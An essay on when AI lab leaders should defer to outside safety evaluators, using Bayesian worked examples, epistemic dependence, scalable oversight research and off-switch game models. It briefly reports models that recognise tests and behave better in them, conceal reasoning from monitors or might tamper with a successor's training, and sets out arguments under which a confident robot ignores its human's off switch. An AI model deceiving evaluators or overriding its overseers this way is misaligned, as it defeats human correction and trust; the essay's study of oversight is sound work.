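# When an overseer should defer to outside expert evaluators it cannot verify

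## The overseer, the evaluator and what cannot be checked

The leaders of an AI laboratory have to decide whether to release a new model. They asked an outside organisation to test it for dangerous behaviour, and the organisation now advises against release. It explained its reasons in a report, but specialists spent weeks designing the tests and interpreting the results, and none of the leaders could redo that work, especially before the decision is due. Several of them think the model is fine. They can hold it back on the organisation's advice or release it anyway, and they are responsible for the result either way.

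In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advice of this kind about an early version of Claude Opus 4. The difficulty is far older than AI, since patients, judges and company boards routinely act on expert opinions they could not have reached or tested themselves. Anyone who has to decide by a deadline whether to follow such an opinion needs to answer two questions. Economists, who treat the problem as one of delegation, have asked how to get good work out of somebody one cannot watch. Philosophers have asked whether it is reasonable to believe something on an expert's word alone.

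### Three roles

The overseer has the authority to make the decision and is responsible for its result. The evaluator is an outside expert body that examines something and reports its overall judgement, or verdict, to the overseer or the public. In AI, the party under examination is the developer, the company that builds the model. A verdict is adverse if it advises against going ahead, and a clearance if it finds no sufficient objection. The overseer defers when it acts as the verdict recommends even though its own judgement would have led it to act differently, so a leadership that already wanted to hold a model back is not deferring when it follows an adverse verdict. Overriding a verdict means acting against it after receiving it. Verifying a verdict means establishing by one's own means whether it is correct, which requires money, time or access.

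A developer deciding about its own model is both the overseer and the party under examination, which is the usual arrangement in AI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives from six companies signed a document at the White House in September 2026 that signalled no government regulation for now and in which the companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The companies still make the decisions, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." The developer knows its model better than the evaluator does, but it also has the most to lose from an adverse verdict. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level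 access in AI safety push* describes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even these evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

When a regulator relies on an auditor, the overseer and the evaluator are separate. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has drawn a comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because such a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic conceded that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that banks do not pick their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters noted.

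The public oversees only its own choices, such as whether to use a product or support a law, and it usually has nothing but a published report to go on. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report, a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is acceptable. One section argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read that section along with material that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, since METR was judging the argument for it. Readers cannot fully check that judgment because they lack some of the material METR read.

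### Four obstacles to checking

The overseer may lack the skill to check an evaluator's findings, even in a company full of AI researchers. Apollo Research grants that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn, but argues that detecting scheming (an AI model covertly working against its developers) takes different skills from building models, and that an evaluator serving several developers can gather those skills in one place. The developer's leaders are laypeople on that subject. The company can hire its own specialists, but its leaders will then be taking the specialists' word instead of the evaluator's. Some of the skill can't be hired yet. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect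 to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, but that won't help with a decision due this month.

Lack of access is a different problem, since even a competent person may not be allowed to look. Most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some material because it could help malicious actors, and other material, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Evaluators also have reason to hide their test questions, because a test loses its value once the developer has seen it (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025). So a developer with complete access to its own model may still be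 unable to see exactly what the evaluator did. Access requires the consent of whoever owns the secret, or a law that compels it. Money cannot buy access directly, but it can pay for a secure room or software that makes consent easier to give.

Lack of time is the easiest obstacle to remove with money. Outside reviewers of AI models have sometimes had no access before release, sometimes less than a week, and sometimes more than twenty working days. An overseer with funds can assign more people to a check, and one that can bear the lost revenue can postpone the release. Some delay remains whatever the budget, because reviewers often need the result of one test to choose the next.

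The last obstacle is that the overseer may never learn whether the evaluator was right. If the leadership holds the model back and nothing terrible happens, it can't tell whether the model was dangerous or harmless, because it would see the same result either way. Releasing the model may not settle the question either. Suppose that one in ten unsafe models causes a disaster after release. An overseer who releases an unsafe model against the evaluator's advice will then see nothing go wrong nine times out of ten, and will probably conclude that the evaluator was too cautious.

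When a company holds back a model, no overseer, whatever its budget, can observe what would have happened if the company had released it. More testing beforehand does not fully make up for this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit working on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Apollo Research (2026) adds a worse possibility, evaluation awareness, in which a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test. Even with unlimited skill, access and time, an overseer could repeat every step of the evaluator's work, reach the same verdict, and share the evaluator's mistake.

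### Delegation and dependence

Economists would recognise the overseer's position as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully see. In the textbook account in CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, the problem requires a conflict of interest and an action that the principal cannot observe, or that a court cannot verify, so that no contract can effectively govern it. *Agency Theory*, an encyclopedia article, separates hidden characteristics, which the principal does not know when it hires, from hidden action, which it cannot see afterwards. For an evaluator, the hidden characteristic would be its competence, and the hidden action would be how hard it looked, or whether it softened a finding to keep a client. The classic papers, including Stephen Ross's of 1973 and Bengt Holmström's of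 1979, are collected in *The Principal Agent Model*. The usual remedies are monitoring and incentives, such as pay that depends on results, and both fit evaluators badly. The overseer lacks the skill, access or time to monitor them, and it cannot pay by results if the model is never deployed, because there is no result to judge the evaluation by.

Even without a conflict of interest, the overseer still depends on the expert. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layman can rationally believe an expert's claim if he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if he has not made the inquiry behind the claim, is not competent to make it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. His reasons concern the expert, for instance that she has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and they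 add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. On this account, scientists are laymen towards each other most of the time, and someone who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. The layman may raise objections, but only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are any good, so he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound to him.

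That is a hard thing to ask of a board, and Hardwig allowed exceptions. A layman may reasonably refuse to defer because the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is protecting an earlier mistake, or is giving way to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layman than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument and ignore the motive. Critics have rejected Hardwig's claim that the layman has no evidence for what the expert asserts. They reply that if an expert of this kind is usually right, her word is evidence. The critics seem right, at least for practical purposes, since an overseer who asks how often such verdicts are correct is already treating the verdict as evidence.

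Hardwig's argument is also about belief, but "do not release" combines a finding about what the model can do or tends to do with a view about how much risk is worth taking. An evaluator's expertise covers the finding, but not obviously the weighing of risk against cost or against what the company owes its users. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) makes a similar point, labeled as opinion, about AI agents in software projects: an agent does not gain the right to make a choice for the engineers just because it foresees the results more accurately than they do.

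### Options besides accepting and overriding

An overseer can wait, but waiting is useful only if it brings new information or a repair. It isn't automatically safe, either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios in November 2026, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, for instance if the model tampers with the training of its successor.

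An overseer can also allow only restricted use of the model. It might release the model to a few customers, switch off the functions that worried the evaluator, or run a monitored trial. This works well when the evaluator has identified a particular danger and the restriction removes it. But if the evaluator concludes that the model hides its intentions, limiting release to fewer customers doesn't solve most of the problem.

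In a partial check, the overseer chooses one finding that would change the decision if it were wrong, and pays someone to reproduce only that finding. Suppose the evaluator reports that the model gave dangerous help in 30 of 100 attempts. The overseer's staff may be unable to design such a test, but they can ask for the 30 transcripts and read them.

An overseer who distrusts one evaluator will naturally ask a second, and there is some experimental evidence on whether this helps. Researchers have compared consultancy, in which one AI model argues for an answer while a weaker judge questions it, with debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments with human and AI judges, who were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the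 time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Nobody assigns evaluators the wrong answer half the time, so a second body probably helps less when the first is honest. Still, hearing an opponent helped the judges, which suggests asking the second body to attack the first verdict and not just give another opinion. Hardwig would add that an overseer who consults a second expert is still relying on experts. If the two disagree and nothing shows which is the better expert, his layman can only suspend belief or choose on some admittedly non-rational basis.

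Finally, an overseer can follow whichever view is more cautious, its own or the evaluator's. It then doesn't have to work out who is right, which suits decisions where a wrong release does far more harm than a wrong delay. But the overseer will hold back more safe models as the number of advisers grows. If five independent bodies each object wrongly to one safe model in ten, at least one of them will object to about 41% of safe models (1 − 0.9⁵), and all of those will be held back. The rule also works only if one option is clearly more cautious, which may not be the case if the model is dangerous on the company's own servers.

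### Why AI alignment makes the question pressing

The experiments with judges and consultants come from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In that research, the work to be checked is the AI's own. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". A hospital board that cannot judge a surgeon can find other surgeons who can, but an overseer of a sufficiently capable AI system may find that nobody, including the evaluator's staff, can redo the work. The overseer then relies on an evaluator, who relies on tests that the AI system may understand better than the evaluator does.

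Staff at the leading companies already describe something like this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that more than two dozen sources said the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's summary of that article, some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. An outside reader cannot check these insiders' accounts either, but the failure they describe would do the most damage to an evaluator's work.

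Debate is one of the proposed remedies. Two capable systems argue, and each round narrows their disagreement until it is small enough for a limited judge to settle, as two accountants might trace a disputed total to a single entry. In theory, this lets a weak judge assess computations far too complex for it to perform itself. The theory has a gap, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), because the judge may verify the right proposition and still adopt an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose for strategic reasons. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys research on how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in capability between overseer and system grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

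## Calculating whether to follow the verdict

Suppose an AI laboratory's leaders think there is a 10% chance that their new model is unsafe before they hear from the evaluator. Releasing an unsafe model would cause a loss of 100 units, and withholding a safe one would cause a loss of 10, mostly in revenue and in benefits that users never get. Releasing a safe model or withholding an unsafe one causes no loss. The evaluator gives an adverse verdict on 80% of unsafe models (its detection rate) and on 20% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). These numbers are invented, but they are enough to calculate how much a verdict is worth to the leaders and how good a reason they would need to override it.

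### The value of a verdict

If the chance that the model is unsafe is p, the expected loss is 100p from releasing it and 10(1 − p) from withholding it. Withholding therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the odds that the model is unsafe, p/(1 − p), exceed 10/100, which is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. The leaders' probability of 10% is just above that threshold, giving an expected loss of 10 units from releasing and 9 from withholding. Without an evaluator, they would withhold the model.

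Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be unsafe. The evaluator would object to 80 of the unsafe models and to 180 of the 900 safe ones. An adverse verdict would therefore be right in 80 cases out of 260, which raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to 30.8%. The evaluator would clear the other 740 models, including 20 unsafe ones, so a clearance lowers the chance to 2.7%.

More than two thirds of the adverse verdicts are mistaken, but the leaders should still follow them, because the 30.8% chance that a model is harmful when the evaluator objects is far above the 9.1% threshold. Leaders who stopped listening because most past objections concerned harmless models would be making a serious error. Wrong objections are common here because most models are safe, and each does only a tenth as much harm as a wrong release.

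If the leaders follow every verdict, they release 20 unsafe models, for a loss of 2,000 units, and withhold 180 safe ones, for a loss of 1,800. The average loss is 3.8 units per model, compared with 9 for always withholding and 10 for always releasing. Following the verdict therefore reduces the loss by 5.2 units per model compared with always withholding, the better of those two policies. An infallible evaluator would reduce it by all 9, so this one achieves a little over half of the largest possible reduction.

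The whole gain comes from the clearances. After an adverse verdict the leaders hold the model back, as they would have done anyway, whereas a clearance lets them release a model they would otherwise have held back. This depends on the leaders' initial estimate. If they had put the chance at 5%, they would have released the model without an evaluator, at an average loss of 5 units. An adverse verdict would then raise the chance to 17.4% and lead them to hold the model back. These more optimistic leaders would be truly deferring when they held a model back, and following the verdicts would still reduce their average loss to 2.9 units per model.

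### When the overseer has evidence of its own

Leaders who want to override an adverse verdict usually have some reason to think the model is safe, and odds make it easy to calculate how strong that reason has to be. An adverse verdict is four times more probable if the model is unsafe than if it is safe (80% against 20%), so its likelihood ratio is 4. The verdict therefore raises the odds that the model is unsafe from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or 0.444. To bring the odds below 0.1, the leaders need independent evidence that favours safety by more than about 4.4 to 1.

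Suppose the laboratory has an in-house test that 90% of safe models and 15% of unsafe ones pass. A pass favours safety by 6 to 1, which lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 6.9%, so the leaders should release it despite the verdict. If 30% of unsafe models pass the test, a pass favours safety by only 3 to 1. The chance then falls only to 12.9%, and the leaders should not release the model. Overriding a clearance takes slightly weaker evidence, which must favour danger by more than 3.6 to 1.

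The leaders can fool themselves with this calculation by counting their general impression that the model is fine twice, since the 10% already includes it. They also need to know how often unsafe models pass the leaders' own test, and they may know this no better than the evaluator's rates.

Overlap between the two bodies of evidence is harder to spot. The figure of 6 to 1 describes all models, but the evaluator has objected to this one. The leaders therefore need to compare the pass rate among safe models that the evaluator wrongly flagged with the pass rate among unsafe models that it correctly flagged. Suppose the quirks that cause the evaluator's false alarms often make safe models fail the in-house test too, so that only 60% of wrongly flagged safe models pass it, while the rate for unsafe models is still 15%. A pass then favors safety by only 4 to 1, which is below 4.4, so the leaders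 should follow the verdict even though the test is as good as before and its result hasn't changed.

Overlap is a bigger problem if the evaluator used the leaders' own evidence. Suppose the leaders' 6 to 1 combines a set of standard tests, worth 3 to 1, with an inspection of training records, worth 2 to 1. If the evaluator read the test results and still objected, its verdict already reflects them, and the leaders should count little more than the 2 to 1 from the training records. That leaves the chance at about 18%. The leaders cannot tell from a bare verdict how much weight the evaluator gave each item, so they can only estimate how much they are double-counting.

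Some evidence is about the verdict rather than the model. The leaders might discover that the evaluator's software was broken and would have reported the same result for any model. The verdict would then be worthless, and the chance would return to 10%. In this example, that still wouldn't justify release, since withholding was the better choice before the evaluator arrived. But slight evidence of safety, stronger than 1.1 to 1, would now be enough to justify release.

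### The off-switch game

AI alignment researchers have studied the same calculation with a machine as the decider. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is good for the human it serves but does not know whether a particular action would be good or bad for that person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot corresponds to the overseer and the human to the evaluator.

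If the human allows the action exactly when it is good for her, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

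Humans make mistakes, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting over the robot's best choice on its own:

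Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event that the human reverses what the robot would have done. The second term is the loss from reversals if they happened at random. In the first term, π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it is slightly better, so the term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the truth. The robot should wait when the first term is larger than the second.

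The 5.2 units in the running example split the same way, although the leaders' beliefs there are not normally distributed. The evaluator clears 74% of models, each time reversing the leaders' default of withholding. Releasing a model is on average one unit worse than withholding it, so clearing the same share at random would lose 0.74 units per model. The evaluator clears mostly safe models, which adds 5.94 units and leaves a net gain of 5.2.

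If the robot is certain what the action is worth, σ² is zero, and waiting for the human makes sense only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model, where a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the earlier assumptions about normal beliefs and typical human errors, and finds that for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

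In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait, but it lost value by waiting when it could have acted, so its designers shouldn't simply make it as unsure as possible. Laboratory leaders also need to match their uncertainty to the evidence, and the formula can't help them do that. If they are wrongly certain that their model is safe, they will enter a tiny σ² and conclude that they should ignore the evaluator.

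### Hearing a verdict and being bound by it

Neth uses a variant of the hotel example to argue against the guarantee that the robot will defer. The robot is now fairly confident that the booking is good, and thinks it is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first adds only 0.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the owner's answer misrepresents what she wants, perhaps because she misspoke or is deceiving herself, the robot does better by booking without asking. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, a robot could be confident enough to ignore its owner.

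Neth argues that this doesn't contradict the theorem that free information can't make a rational decider worse off in expectation, because deferring is different from learning. A robot that defers has to do what the owner says, so it gains information but loses the option to act against her answer. If it could hear her answer and then choose freely, listening would never make it worse off in expectation. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40, because the robot would book the hotel whatever she said.

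The same gap appears in the running example if the evaluator is poor. With a detection rate of 25%, leaders who had promised to follow every verdict would lose 9.3 units per model. Leaders who heard the verdict and then decided for themselves would realise that a clearance from this evaluator isn't good enough, withhold every model, and lose 9. By this calculation, an overseer that will reason flawlessly after the verdict arrives should never promise to follow it, but people who badly want to release a product may not reason that well.

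Neth also argues that once signals can mislead, whether the robot in the off-switch game defers depends on its prior beliefs, and specifying those correctly may be as hard as writing down exactly what humans want, which nobody knows how to do. The game appealed to researchers partly because a robot that always deferred wouldn't need to be told what humans want. Similarly, two leaderships with the same evaluator and the same costs can reach opposite conclusions if one starts with a probability of 10% and the other with 2%. At 2%, an adverse verdict raises the probability only to 7.5%, which is below the threshold, so the leaders will release the model.

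In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and her assistant knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, while new code on the old system crashes the computer. The pair earns 1 on average if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even a perfectly rational human who shares her assistant's goals should not get the final say on everything.

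Garber and colleagues also identify two cases of complete overlap in which one side can safely decide alone. The assistant can always defer if its observations are redundant given the human's, and it never needs to defer if the human's are redundant given its own. Likewise, leaders should follow the verdict when the evaluator has already seen all their evidence and weighed it correctly, and decide for themselves when they receive all the evaluator's evidence and can interpret it. Most real cases fall between these two, where the theory offers no simple rule. Giving the human more information can even make it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

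*The Oversight Game* (2025) covers repeated decisions and includes the off-switch game as a special case. At each step, an AI system chooses between acting and asking, and it learns to ask when the risk is high and to act when it is safe. An overseer with many releases to approve could similarly consult the evaluator only about the models it is least sure of.

### A decider whose own model is wrong

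All of these calculations start from the decider's own beliefs, which could be badly mistaken. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who sometimes gives bad ones. The robot infers what she wants from her orders and decides each time whether to obey. If its model of her is correct, acting on its own best estimate is at least as good as obeying every order, and it is better unless she never errs.

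They then simulated robots with faulty models. Some models lacked features that the human cared about, much as a car might choose routes by speed and fuel use without knowing that its passenger gets carsick. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than robots with a correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

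Missing a consideration is the dangerous kind of error for overseers, because they can't see it in their own reasoning. Leaders who have never thought about whether a model behaves differently during tests will think an evaluator who objects on those grounds is simply mistaken. Their calculation will be correct given their beliefs, so overriding the evaluator will look well justified.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period as a remedy. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, estimates the preferences that make that order most probable (maximum likelihood estimation). If its model can represent what the human really wants, the estimate should nearly always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped the robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt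 the others' performance in the end.

A laboratory's leadership could do something similar by writing down its own view before each verdict, following the verdicts for a while, and asking whether it can explain the evaluator's objections once it has heard them. But a laboratory makes few release decisions, so ten of them could take years. The robot's check also relies on the human knowing what she wants. An incompetent evaluator would also raise objections that make no sense, so the leadership could learn that something is wrong without learning whether its own model or the evaluator's is at fault.

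The same simulations and proofs support using rules that don't depend on a precise guess about the other party's reliability. The theoretically optimal robot can go wrong if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, while a robot using maximum likelihood acts the same way whatever it believes about the human's errors. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. The case for leaning towards deference is weaker with an outside evaluator, because the human in these models is the authority on her own preferences and an evaluator has no comparable authority. Leaning towards deference is still a reasonable default for leaders judging a new kind of danger.

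### When deferring is best for every decision

The leaders in the example face one decision. Philosophers have asked more generally how a person's probabilities must relate to an expert's for it to make sense to defer to the expert on every decision. They call the expert's probabilities an expert function. Under the simplest principle, Reflection, a person who learns the expert's probabilities should adopt them.

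Reflection breaks down when the expert is modest, which in this literature means unsure whether its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. An evaluator might think that its methods are probably the right ones but might not be. Someone who assumes that this evaluator is the expert is assuming something the evaluator itself is unsure of, and so cannot consistently copy all its opinions. The philosophers Ned Hall and Adam Elga, among others, proposed instead adopting the opinions the expert would have if it also learned that it was the expert. This repair rests on the sensible idea that someone who knows something the expert doesn't should ask what the expert would think after learning it.

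Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that this repair permits too much. If two possibilities, A and B, seem equally likely, and an expert will give 80% to whichever is false, anyone who bets as the expert recommends is certain to lose. Yet the repaired principle allows deference to this expert, because it depends only on what the expert would think after learning that its opinions were the expert ones. That fact would reveal which possibility was true, so the informed opinions would be correct even though the actual ones are always misleading.

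Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's probabilities, rather than one's own, settle any decision one might face. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Under total trust, given that the expert's estimate of any quantity, such as the damage a model would cause, is at least t, one's own estimate must also be at least t, for every value of t. Total trust is also provably equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, but only if one accepts a wide range of measures as reasonable.

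An onlooker can totally trust an expert without adopting its probabilities. Suppose again that A and B seem equally likely, but that this expert will be 90% sure of A if A is true and 80% sure of B if B is true. Learning either number would make the onlooker certain of the answer, so the onlooker's probabilities would then differ from the expert's. The onlooker should still want the expert to decide. Total trust is even possible when an expert is somewhat overconfident on a particular question. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, an expert says "60%" in cases where the claim is true only half the time, and is certain and correct in all other cases. Someone with no better than even odds can still totally trust it on that question.

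Trusting an expert about every yes-or-no claim is not enough to justify following its choices. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample, a gamble with three possible results that pay 29, −3 and −13. Every opinion the expert might hold favours taking the gamble, but a person who trusts the expert on each claim still expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The case is contrived, but overseers do choose between full release, limited release and no release, with harms of very different sizes. Trusting an evaluator on the question "is it dangerous?" therefore doesn't automatically justify letting it choose among those options.

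The evaluator in the running example meets a much weaker condition. These leaders' threshold for withholding the model is 9.1%, and the verdict is useful to them because a clearance puts the chance below that threshold and an adverse verdict puts it above. The same verdicts would be useful to any overseer with the same starting beliefs and a threshold between 2.7% and 30.8%. An overseer with a threshold of 1%, perhaps because it fears a much worse accident, would withhold the model after either verdict. So a bare "release" or "do not release" can't support deference on every decision. An evaluator that reported a probability might, since each overseer could compare it with its own threshold.

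Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that most real deference covers only some questions, as when people trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They conjecture that total trust on a limited question is equivalent to wanting the expert to settle every decision that depends on it, but have proved only one direction. This limited trust is the kind relevant to an overseer, which can trust an evaluator about whether a model is dangerous while setting the costs of 100 and 10 itself.

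### How wrong the rates can be

The main weakness of the calculation is that overseers rarely know the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. An evaluator may have examined only a few dozen models, and overseers can seldom find out which of its verdicts were right. The evaluator also has a better idea than the overseers of how thorough its work was. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a similar asymmetry to the off-switch family of models. The AI system has private information about how good its proposals are likely to be, and the human has to choose whether to override them without that information.

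The leaders can at least calculate how much each number could change before they should stop following the verdicts. The table varies each number while holding the others fixed.

| Number in the example | Value | Following both verdicts is best if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance that the model is unsafe | 10% | between 2.4% and 28.6% |
| Cost of releasing an unsafe model | 100 | between 22.5 and 360 |
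| Detection rate | 80% | above 28% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | below 78% |

These ranges are wide. Even if the evaluator missed seven in ten unsafe models, following its verdicts would still be slightly better than always withholding. The 28% is the detection rate at which the two policies lose the same amount. If d is the detection rate, following the verdicts loses 10(1 − d) units from unsafe models that get through and 1.8 from false alarms, which equals the 9 units lost by always withholding when d is 0.28. Below that rate, clearances are too unreliable to act on, and the leaders should withhold the model whatever the evaluator reports. They still have no reason to override adverse verdicts, because following those would also have them withhold the model.

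A poor detection rate has the opposite effect on leaders who start at 5%, making them less cautious. They would release the model by default, so a verdict is useful to them only if an objection would change their decision. That requires a detection rate above 38%. Below that, they should release the model even if the evaluator objects. Leaders who argue that they may release a model because an evaluator's tests are unreliable are relying more on their own starting probability than on any flaw in the tests.

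For a single decision, only the average detection rate matters. If the leaders think the rate is equally likely to be 80% or 10%, they can use 45% and follow the verdict. But the average has to be right for the specific model they are considering, and it will be lower if that model recognises tests and behaves well in them. If 65% of unsafe models could do this and so always passed, an evaluator that caught 80% of the rest would have an overall detection rate of 28%.

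The stakes matter more. If releasing an unsafe model would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the leaders should withhold it even after a clearance, unless the detection rate is above 92.8%. That is much harder to establish than a rate above 28%. The evaluator can rule out a rate of 28% or less at the usual 5% significance level by catching three known unsafe models in a row. To rule out 92.8% or less, it would have to catch 41 in a row, all of them similar to the model the leaders are deciding about.

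## Judging an evaluator's competence without redoing its work

Overseers almost never know an evaluator's detection rate, so they have to estimate it from other evidence about the evaluator. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and ratings, their interests, and their track records. An overseer with only one evaluator is often in the same position, because its own technical staff disagree with the evaluator.

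Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Knowing more than everyone else isn't enough, so even the best AI evaluator available might not qualify. Goldman would call someone an expert only in a weak sense if they knew every published test and every dispute about those tests but were mostly wrong about which models are dangerous.

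### Arguments

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. But a layperson can still see whether the experts in a dispute answer each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the layperson can't judge the answers. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since well-coached witnesses reply that way too.

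An overseer can get evidence of an evaluator's competence by asking the evaluator and the overseer's own staff to answer each other's objections in writing. This exchange may be unfair to the evaluator, because a developer's staff know the model better and may outnumber the evaluator's. The evaluator may also have a good answer that it has promised to keep confidential. A failure to reply is evidence against the evaluator only if it had the time, data and permission to reply.

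### When other evaluators agree

Goldman showed that a second evaluator's objection to a model may add nothing to the first's. It strengthens the case only if the second evaluator is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The table applies this to the running example, where the leaders start at 10% and the first evaluator's objection has a likelihood ratio of 4.

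| How the second evaluator behaves when the first objects | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the objection | 4 | 30.8% |
| Agrees 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong | 4 | 30.8% |
| Agrees 90% of the time if the first is right, 60% if it is wrong | 6 | 40.0% |
| Judges independently, with the same error rates | 16 | 64.0% |

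Goldman concluded that laypeople shouldn't simply side with the larger group, because a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can deserve more weight. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) accepted that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejected the principle behind Goldman's argument, saying that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has also argued against requiring experts to form their beliefs independently.

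A follower's choice of whom to follow can be informative, which supports the critics. Suppose the leaders think their evaluator is equally likely to be as good as the one in the example or to object to half of all models at random. Its objection then raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to only 17.1%. Suppose a second body, which has never examined the model, then endorses the verdict. If that body endorses 90% of objections from competent evaluators and 10% of those from evaluators that object at random, its endorsement raises the chance further, to 27.1%.

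Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because this follower agrees more often when the first evaluator is right. But he explained such cases by supposing that the second expert could have noticed the first one's mistake about the question itself. This follower couldn't have, because it only knows something about the evaluator. Its endorsement is therefore useful when the overseer is unfamiliar with the evaluator, but adds nothing if the overseer already knows the evaluator's error rates.

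Coady also drew on economists' work on information cascades, in which people who choose one after another copy earlier choices and stop using their own information. Later agreement is then very weak evidence. Barnett proposes in *Belief Dependence* that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two experts would agree, their shared view is no stronger evidence than the view of one of them alone. An overseer could apply this test before commissioning a second opinion.

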